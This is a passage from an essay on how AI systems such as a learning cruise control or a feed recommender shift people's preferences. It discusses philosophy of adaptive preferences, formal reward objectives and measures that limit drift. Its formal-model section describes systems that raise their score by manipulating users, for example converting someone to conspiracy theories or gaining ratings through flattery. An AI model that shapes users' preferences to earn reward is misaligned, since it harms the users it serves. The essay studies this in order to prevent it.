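Designers could instead give changed preferences weight only if the change was legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns people whose moral judgements vary over time, suggests reweighting answers after a legitimate change and treating random variation as noise. Later answers may deserve more weight if people have thought the matter through by then. This is sensible, but designers would need a way to identify legitimate changes, which the weighting was supposed to make unnecessary.

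### What she would have wanted without the car

Another option is to count the preferences the rider would have developed if the car had stayed at two seconds. This doesn't hold her to the tastes she had in January. If moving to a crowded city would have made her comfortable with 1.6 seconds anyway, that part of the change isn't attributed to the car. Carroll's earlier work on recommender systems used this idea for one of its safe shifts.

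If nothing else would have changed her, this imaginary self still rates a 1.2-second gap at 3. But she has never lived with that gap, so it isn't obvious why her opinion of it should matter. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. He concludes that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you should do for your own good.

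The rider's case is the reverse of the marriage case, because she prefers whichever gap she has been living with. Bykvist's principle excludes her imaginary self's 3 and her June self's 5 for the gap she gave up. That leaves a 9 for the life with the short gap and an 8 for the life with the long one, so the principle favors the short gap. Many people will find this result too favorable to the car. The same reasoning would favor a system that made people delighted with something worthless, which suggests that being pleased with one's life isn't all that matters.

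### Sour grapes and accepted deprivation

Philosophers have discussed this worry under the name of *adaptive preferences*, which people form or change to fit the options they have. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Counting only his satisfaction would miss this, since he is no less satisfied without grapes he doesn't want. Similarly, if the car offers no way to choose a longer gap, the company can't defend leaving that option out by pointing out that riders like the short one.

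Elster holds that these changes happen without the person's control or awareness. He contrasts them with learning, deliberately shaping one's own character, and manipulation by someone else. He also offers a partial test. If someone is free both to have a thing and to do without it, necessity can't have shaped her wish for it. The rider would pass this test if the car had a working gap control. Passing would rule out sour grapes, but months of riding may still have formed her taste through habit.

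Amartya Sen worries less about how such preferences form than about what people lack. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes someone poor, overworked and ill whom religion or propaganda has made content. His contentment doesn't mean he is doing well. People with little hope cope by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities", so the strength of their desires is a poor guide to what they would value on "serious and fearless reflection". Sen still accepts that desires are evidence of what people value and that happiness is part of a good life.

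In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum reports a case that Sen uses. In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Among the widowers, 45.6% called it ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although the widows tended to be worse nourished and in poorer health. A system that learned from such complaints would have prioritized the widowers for medical care.

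Nussbaum also met women in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached their village, they apparently didn't regard their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded water and electricity from the local government and were much less content, so judged by satisfaction alone, the programme had made things worse.

But adapting to circumstances is often reasonable. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds give up the idea and are probably better off for it, and that she once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. These changes fit the fox's pattern too. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that Elster's definition describes only a process and includes no objective idea of wellbeing. Nussbaum argues that such an idea is needed to separate the would-be opera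 singer from the women without clean water, and she bases hers on a list of central human capabilities, which includes bodily health.

Some defenders of adaptive preferences would let the person herself draw the distinction. If someone too short for professional basketball becomes a coach, and still endorses her new ambition when she thinks about how she came to have it, nothing seems wrong with it. This approach respects her judgment, but it works least well for people whose circumstances have also shaped what they endorse.

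If the car brakes so quickly that a 1.2-second gap is as safe for the rider as a two-second one, she has lost nothing important and resembles the coach. If the shorter gap makes an injury appreciably more likely, her contentment is no better evidence than the widows' answers.

### What she would endorse on informed reflection

Sen's phrase about fearless reflection suggests asking what the rider would want if she knew the facts and thought about them calmly. The company could show her how the gap had shrunk, how that affects the risk of injury, and whether shorter gaps save the company money. If she still preferred 1.2 seconds, that preference would deserve more weight than her June rating alone.

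Nussbaum examines a detailed version of this approach, which the philosopher Richard Brandt called *cognitive psychotherapy*. A person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts, without rewards, punishments, value-laden language or pressure from anyone prestigious. Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational. He expected the process to remove desires that rest on false beliefs or untypical examples, and exaggerated desires that come from early deprivation, such as a rich man's insistence on eating stale bread because he grew up poor.

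Brandt meant the method to be free of value judgements, but Nussbaum argues that it isn't. Nobody can call a desire for money exaggerated without some idea of how much people should care about money. Even the ban on pressure reflects a belief in independence. Reflection can still be useful, but her objection means that whoever designs the procedure influences the result.

The rider's reflection has a more practical weakness, because she reflects with the preferences she has in June. Facts about braking may correct a false belief that the gap is safe, but they can't remove her acquired enjoyment of it. A trial period at two seconds, like the one that would strengthen her consent, would help more. Reflection seems the best of the answers so far for ordinary matters of taste, provided someone other than the company checks what she is told.

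### When influence becomes manipulation

As with consent, influence alone isn't the problem, since a good music teacher also leaves pupils wanting things they didn't want before.

A teacher gives reasons, while the car worked by habit and bypassed the rider's judgement, but this may not be enough to distinguish them, because much good education also relies on habit. A child can come to love the piano by practising scales, without reasoning her way to it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) traces the view that moral education should shape desires through practice back to Aristotle, and notes that societies also try to change people's taste for smoking.

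Secrecy is more suspicious, because the rider couldn't object to steps too small to notice. If the display had announced each change, she might have stopped the changes at 1.8 seconds. However, people also pick up their friends' tastes without noticing, and nobody has manipulated them. Open influence can still be harmful, as a gambling advertisement can be.

It also matters whose interest the influence serves. Nussbaum quotes John Stuart Mill's claim that men wanted more than obedience from women, and therefore "turned the whole force of education to effect their purpose". This influence was open and worked partly through schooling, but it served the men and harmed the women. The rider has a similar complaint if the operator shortens gaps to fit in more trips per day. Profit alone doesn't make influence objectionable, since piano teachers also charge for lessons. A better test is whether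 the operator would have changed her tastes in the same way if it had gained nothing.

Reversibility is harder to interpret. Elster expects preferences that come from learning to last, and adaptive ones to change back with the circumstances, as when someone prefers the city while living there and the country after moving. By this test, if the rider came to prefer two seconds again after a month at that gap, she had adapted to the short gap rather than learned something about it. But a preference can last without coming from learning, since an addiction can also be hard to reverse. And an influence the rider can undo is usually less harmful to her than one she can't.

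None of these tests works by itself. Together they make a fairly strong case against the car if it gave no reasons, hid the change and served the operator. The case is much weaker if the car announced the change and the rider could reverse it with one button.

### A model in which the reward can change

Carroll and Foote's paper turns the question of whose verdict counts into mathematics. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system in state s takes action a, reaches state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The scoring rule R never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can score differently as the person changes. The system's actions affect both the world and the person:

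T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The model includes the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next state of mind, given the current state of each and the action. Carroll and colleagues call it a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores seeing them at −100, but one exposure makes him a believer, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. Three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than doing nothing if doing nothing scores zero. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

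The system has exact data on how Bob would score everything in either state of mind, but no course of action is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues call such cases *normatively ambiguous*, and note that the same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence looks desirable. If the numbers described a man who hated opera until he heard one, many people would be glad that the system had taken him to it.

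They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards any change that wins final approval |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock preferences in, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
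| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives no credit for better preferences than those, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with all influence on preferences forbidden | Often leaves little to do but nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Permits influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
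| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward means judging each trip by the preferences the rider has at the time. Carroll and colleagues consider it the closest match for recommender systems that use reinforcement learning. They prove that, in a simple setting with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them, such a system will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward is higher after the change. Suppose the car switched abruptly to 1.2 seconds and the rider needed 20 trips to get used to it. She would rate those trips 3 instead of 8, a total loss of 100 points. Each later trip would gain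 one point, so another 100 trips would make up the loss. Switching in small steps reduces the initial loss.

Final reward is even more permissive. An AI optimizing it would convert Bob in a single step, because Bob scores the exposure after he has become a believer. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training assistants, in which people judge answers after reading them. This helps explain why flattery gets high ratings.

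A system that relies on initial preferences gains nothing by changing what it will be scored on, which looks safer. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer and draw him back if he starts to doubt. The system can even have a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates the life and scores every further step at −10, although the assistant has done exactly what he wanted by his original standard.

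The natural shifts objective fails in the same example, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, since the system is rewarded for clickbait immediately and the user loses trust only later.

The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It first requires that a course of action π be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have:

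EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every θ

EU stands for expected total reward. Among the courses of action that pass, the standard accepts only those that can't be made better according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another. The car could brake more smoothly if both of the rider's selves liked that, but it couldn't shorten the gap to 1.2 seconds, because her January self would object. This protects her, but it also gives a veto to every self she might become. An opera-loving friend who had to meet this standard could never take her to an opera she would at first dislike.

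A car also has no obvious way of doing nothing, since even keeping a fixed gap changes what she is used to. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice.

The eight objectives fail for related reasons. If the score depends on preferences that the system can change, the system can raise its score by changing them. Forbidding all influence prevents this, but also prevents the system from teaching anyone anything. Requiring unanimity allows some influence, but so little that useful systems may fail the test. To do better, designers have to decide which changes are good for people, and they can't derive that from the mathematics. The examples are small and deliberately simple, and they don't prove that no better objective exists. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing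 selves.

Kanwal and Tran agree that unanimity would often recommend inaction, and propose accepting influence but limiting it. In their sketch, a system tries to improve a person's estimated wellbeing without exceeding certain limits. One limit concerns conflict between a person's urges, goals, identity and values:

Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

D measures how strongly these layers of preference disagree at time t, given the situation s. The factor γ can make later conflicts count for less, and ε is the total conflict allowed. Another limit requires that people endorse what happened when they look back from the end. On its own, this limit would have the same flaw as final reward, since a converted Bob endorses his conversion. It therefore needs a separate limit on how far the system may shift someone's preferences, which Kanwal and Tran also want. Someone still has to choose the limits, but a designer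 can set a cautious one without first deciding which of the rider's selves is right.

### Standards instead of preferences

Perhaps the rider's preferences are the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that theories of rational choice don't determine which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that all stakeholders agree on.

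*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this argument to the ratings used to train assistants. A rater paid to compare two answers mostly judges which is the better answer of its kind, rather than reporting her own wishes. On this view, training on ratings already teaches standards, but they are the standards raters held when the company collected the data.

A car's role resembles a chauffeur's. A good chauffeur adjusts to a passenger's tastes, but doesn't secretly accustom her to close following, and refuses to tailgate even if she enjoys it. By this standard, we can clearly judge the rider's car without deciding whether her earlier or later preferences matter more. But a good chauffeur also does what the passenger likes within the limits of safe driving, so role standards narrow the problem without removing it. If every gap between 1.2 and two seconds is safe, the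 car should choose among them according to her preferences, and we still have to decide which of those preferences count.

Another option is to aim for the rider's wellbeing. Sen proposes judging people's standard of living by what they are able to do and be. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) extends this idea to AI systems that shape what people want. It holds that satisfying a preference the system induced is not the same as flourishing. People also need real options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, and the freedom to revise their aims. By this standard, the rider's rating of 9 matters less than whether she could still choose two seconds and would know what that choice involved.

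The usual objection is that this is paternalistic, because a company would decide what is good for a competent adult who has said what she likes. Many users would share this concern. Respondents in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) often said that AI should "leave the decision to the human". But they were talking about AI that tries to influence its users, so their comments count equally against a car that quietly changes what its riders like.

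Nussbaum has faced the same charge over telling poor women what they should want. She replies that accepting every existing preference isn't neutral, because it favours whatever conditions produced those preferences. She still gives people's desires some weight, and finds it significant that the women in Andhra Pradesh wouldn't choose to go back to their old conditions. Her political goal is to make sure people can have certain things, without forcing anyone to use them. A carmaker could follow the same principle by keeping the longer gap available and leaving the choice to the rider.

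Nussbaum is defending basic political principles for nations, with clean water and freedom from violence at stake, and that doesn't entitle a company to override someone's taste in music or driving. The paternalism objection is therefore strong against a car that keeps to two seconds in June for the rider's own good, but it has little force against a rule that the car mustn't shift her tastes without telling her, because that rule overrides nothing she has chosen.

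### The people in the car ahead

The example assumed that the shorter gap endangered nobody else, which is rarely true on real roads. Even if the rider came to love a half-second gap, and all her past, future and well-informed selves agreed, the people in the car ahead would still bear part of the risk.

Whichever of the rider's preferences count, other people's safety has to limit how the car acts on them. Even the cautious unanimity test consults only the person whose preferences may change, so a car could pass it while frightening everyone in front. Role standards do better because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would include everyone affected in setting them. Once a minimum gap protects other people, the rider's preferences can decide how much further back the car stays.

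## Ways to limit unwanted drift

A carmaker can limit how much its cruise control changes the commuter's preferences even if it hasn't decided which of them should count. It can intervene when the car records her reactions, when software interprets them and when an update changes the car. The commuter can also intervene if the car has the right controls. Comparing her with other drivers can reveal drift that nobody has noticed.

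### Collecting less and learning in private

The simplest measure is not to record a reaction. A car without a cabin camera can't learn from a passenger's frown. But collecting less data can make the rest easier to misread. Without a rear camera, for example, the car might miss that a commuter pressed the accelerator because of a van behind her.

Other methods let a company learn from people while seeing less of their data. In the original form of *federated learning*, which dates from 2016, each device trains the shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. A server then averages the changes from many devices. *Differential privacy* adds random noise so that the outcome hardly depends on any one person. In its basic form, it guarantees for every possible outcome that

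P(outcome with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without her data)

and that the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The closer ε is to zero, the less anyone can work out about her from the trained model.

This protection can have very little effect on how well a product works for users. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trains models for its Android keyboard. Phones now upload the data itself in encrypted form, and only programs on a public list can decrypt it, inside protected hardware designed to keep even Google's staff out. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the new model used a third of the old one's *privacy budget*, which limits how much a model can reveal about one person. People typed about as fast with the new model and changed its suggestions about as often. The models trained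 so far are small, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that such hardware has known security weaknesses.

In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) tested a film recommender that kept viewing histories on its 22 users' devices. The recommender learned from these users for 53 days, and they clicked on about two-thirds of its personalised suggestions throughout.

A system can change people's tastes even if it keeps their data private. The commuter's gap shrinks according to the same equations wherever the computer is, so a car that never sent data to its maker would shorten its gap just as fast. Differential privacy doesn't prevent drift in the shared model either, because it hides what is peculiar to one driver and preserves what drivers have in common. If a million drivers have each come to accept a gap 0.3 seconds shorter, the noise it adds almost cancels out in the average,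 and the model learns the shorter gap.

### Asking people later

Surveys can correct misreadings of behaviour, especially if they reach people after an impulse has passed. The dating app Hinge asks users how their dates went, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. Some platforms at a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues ask users about their last visit when they return. A car could ask the commuter on a Sunday evening, when she is neither late nor in traffic, whether the gap had suited her that week.

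In the best-documented tests, platforms survey people right after a video instead. When Meta added its survey-trained model to the ranking of Facebook Reels and tested it on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test on a short-video platform in which both satisfaction and watch time improved. A company may therefore lose no engagement in the short run by using surveys, although a one-week test can't show whether people are better off a year later.

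The choice of question matters too. Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers raised the accuracy of predictions about who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%, while asking whether a video was worth people's time made no significant difference. In a 14-day test, ranking by predicted answers reduced "not interested" taps by 2.6% and increased visits per user by 0.03%. The researchers don't claim to have shown long-run benefits. Their question may be the wrong one for limiting drift, because someone with a habit she regrets would also say she is likely to return.

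Other ranking changes involve clearer trade-offs. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative feeds. Two of them, one that added news and one that demoted toxic posts, each significantly reduced hostility between the parties. But across all five, people's ratings of their experience fell by 0.038 standard deviations, slightly more than hostility did. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the feeds needed more testing with users, or that news about the other side is depressing.

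Making a feed more diverse doesn't have to make a platform less enjoyable. Northwestern (2026) describes a two-month experiment on the social network Bluesky in which a more diverse feed, less dominated by a few extreme users, contained less toxic content. After the US election, its users enjoyed the platform more than people with an engagement-based feed did. But Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not apply to other platforms.

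Ranking by what people say they value has a different drawback. The researchers who compared X users' values with their feeds have built a browser extension that reorders posts to match a user's stated values, but one of them, Ziv Epstein, warns in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that it could merely echo people's tastes. Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy when they ranked tweets by users' stated wishes and broke ties in favour of tweets without attacks on political opponents. This feed satisfied users' stated wishes equally well and was much less divisive.

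Surveys can't undo a change in the person who answers them. The rider who came to love a 1.2-second gap would still give it a 9 in June. Waiting a week for her answer would remove the effect of an impulse, but not of an acquired taste. A system that plans ahead to maximise future survey scores also gains by making people easier to please, just as it would with clicks. A company can reduce both problems by surveying people before the system has had time to influence them and keeping those answers for comparison, much as the safe shifts do.

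### Limits on what the system learns

Schwager and colleagues' proposal to learn only from repeated corrections would prevent many mistakes. Suppose the car changes its gap only if the commuter makes the same correction on at least three of five drives. If she is late one morning in ten, at random, the chance that lateness alone changes the gap in any given five drives is less than 1%. However, the car would also ignore preferences that matter only occasionally, such as wanting more room in fog. The rule doesn't stop gradual drift either, because a driver who always wants a slightly shorter gap makes the same correction on every drive.

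A fixed safety limit applies regardless of what caused the drift. Engineers have to base it on braking distances and reaction times, because a limit based on what drivers accept would move with their tolerance. They can also limit how fast the car shortens its following gap, for example to no more than 0.05 seconds a month.

The table applies both limits to the earlier example of the commuter who always wants a gap 0.1 seconds shorter than the one she is used to. It starts after ten drives, when the car keeps a 1.43-second gap, and assumes 21 drives a month.

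| Limits | Gap after one month | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 s | 0.91 s | 0.38 s |
| Floor of 1.2 seconds | 1.26 s | 1.20 s | 1.20 s |
| At most 0.05 seconds shorter a month | 1.38 s | 1.28 s | 1.13 s |
| Both | 1.38 s | 1.28 s | 1.20 s |

The floor rules out the most dangerous gaps, but the car still reaches a 1.2-second gap in under six weeks. With both limits, it takes nearly five months, which gives the commuter and the company more time to notice, though she ends up wanting a 1.1-second gap in either case.

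A monthly limit can even cause drift. If it applied from the first drive, the car would need a year to get from two seconds to the 1.4 she originally wanted, and meanwhile she would get used to longer gaps. A better design would let the car adapt to her quickly at first and limit only later changes. It would also let her lengthen the gap at any time, such as when a baby is in the back seat.

Some fixed rules are possible for feeds and assistants, although they have no obvious equivalent of a safe following distance in driving. An assistant should always tell users when a booking has failed, even if they rate the news badly. A feed could limit how fast any one topic's share grows, though this would also slow its response to a user's new interest, such as opera.

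Keeping personal learning out of the shared model stops drift from spreading between people. If the carmaker based next year's factory setting on the gaps its cars had learned, new drivers would start with a gap that earlier drivers had gradually got used to. Separation doesn't stop drift between the commuter and her own car, though, and it keeps other drivers from benefiting from useful things her car learns.

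A compromise is to share only some of what the car learns. *Personalized Federated Learning of Driver Prediction Models for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found drawbacks in standard federated learning when robots move in similar ways but have different goals, and proposed combining shared and individual knowledge. A carmaker could similarly pool data on how lorries brake while keeping each driver's preferred distance in her own profile.

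### Notice, reset and pause

Participants in the Porsche study wanted the car to tell them what it had learned. A useful message would show the commuter that her gap has shrunk from two seconds in January to 1.6 seconds now, and let her change it on the same screen. She could then correct what the car had learned from a month of late mornings. But awareness alone may not prevent drift. Most of the Leeds drivers considered a half-second gap unsafe, yet they followed more closely after experiencing it.

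A reset may not last long. Suppose the commuter in the shrinking-gap example has got used to 1.2 seconds and resets the car to two seconds. Her corrections would bring it back to 1.23 seconds within five drives. If she also paused the learning and left the gap at two seconds for 20 drives, she would get used to about 1.9 seconds and want 1.8. The pause makes the reset far more effective, but the gap would feel much too long at first.

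Tests of such controls on real platforms have mostly measured whether they change what people see. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla Foundation study, examined YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers. The most effective control, "don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, according to Engadget. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%.

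A newer test found that TikTok's "not interested" button was more effective. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on the mobile app that behaved as if they were interested in one topic. They then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts to test different reactions from the same starting point. In an initial test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "not interested". The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history.

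The researchers then ran the main experiment five times for each of three topics. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting and began watching the topic again. The researchers counted a relapse when such an account received significantly more videos on the topic than one that was still objecting.

| Topic | "Not interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "not interested" |
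|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The relapses are somewhat excusable, since a user who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind about them. Someone trying to stop betting has more reason to want their earlier request to stand. Kaplan and colleagues also note that users have to open the share menu or press and hold a video to find the button, and that real people are less persistent than automated accounts. The results may soon be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that rerunning earlier audits three years later gave significantly different results, as did small changes in how the automated accounts behaved.

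Even a well-designed control helps only the people who use it. On most platforms at the workshop, no more than a few percent of people used ranking controls other than following accounts, though one platform increased use as much as tenfold by making them more prominent. Defaults also have a large effect. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

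The 22 people in the film study were far more active and changed settings 248 times, but they had joined a study about control. They could switch between personalised suggestions and a more varied mix, and they clicked on 65.4% of the personalised suggestions and 62.1% of those in the varied mix. With only 1,867 recommendations, that difference could easily be due to chance. Variety may therefore reduce clicks less than companies fear, at least for people who can turn it off.

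### Comparison groups

To measure the induced shift, a company could randomly assign drivers to a learning cruise control, one fixed at two seconds, or none. At the start and again after six months, every driver would choose a gap in the same test car after a week of driving by hand. The results might look like this invented example:

| Group | Average gap chosen in January | In July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
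| No cruise control | 1.80 s | 1.70 s | −0.10 s |
| Fixed at two seconds | 1.80 s | 1.75 s | −0.05 s |
| Learning | 1.80 s | 1.50 s | −0.30 s |

The drivers without cruise control show the ordinary change, perhaps caused by heavier traffic. The learning group changed by 0.20 seconds more, which is the average induced shift. The fixed version also left its drivers preferring a slightly longer gap than they otherwise would have, so a company that compared only the two kinds of cruise control would attribute 0.25 seconds to the learning. Because these figures are averages, nobody can tell from them how much of the commuter's own change the car caused.

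The company also has to measure the right outcomes over a long enough period. For a car, the outcomes might include near misses, hard braking and drivers' satisfaction months later. Most platforms don't run holdouts longer than three months, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. Its report *Better Feeds* (2025) calls for continuous holdouts of at least a year, with published results and independent audits.

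Small services would find it hard to detect how ranking changes affect broad outcomes such as well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that these changes typically shift such outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A standard test needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations.

People who stop using a system can distort the comparison. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) argues that when some kinds of users leave faster than others, a change that is harmful in the long run can look like an improvement in a short test. If drivers who dislike the learning car sell it, those who remain will seem content, so researchers need to follow up with the drivers who left.

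Occasionally returning each car to its default for a week or two gives some evidence about individuals, such as whether the commuter's new taste is reversible, although that may be too short a time to tell. Starting these trials at random times for different drivers would help separate their effects from those of the season. The car must warn the driver before the change, because an unexpected following distance could be dangerous.

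Long comparisons also raise an ethical problem. For a year or more, some people get a version that the company may believe is worse, and if the learning version turns out to be harmful, the people using it are harmed while the researchers wait for results. The company can lessen the problem by recruiting volunteers, giving every group the same safety fixes and deciding in advance what result would end the trial. But volunteers who know that the study is about drift may watch their own habits more closely, which could hide some of the effect.

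A study of drift also requires months of records, which conflicts with the goal of collecting less data. Differential privacy eases this conflict by letting researchers compare the groups using noisy averages, without seeing any one driver's history.
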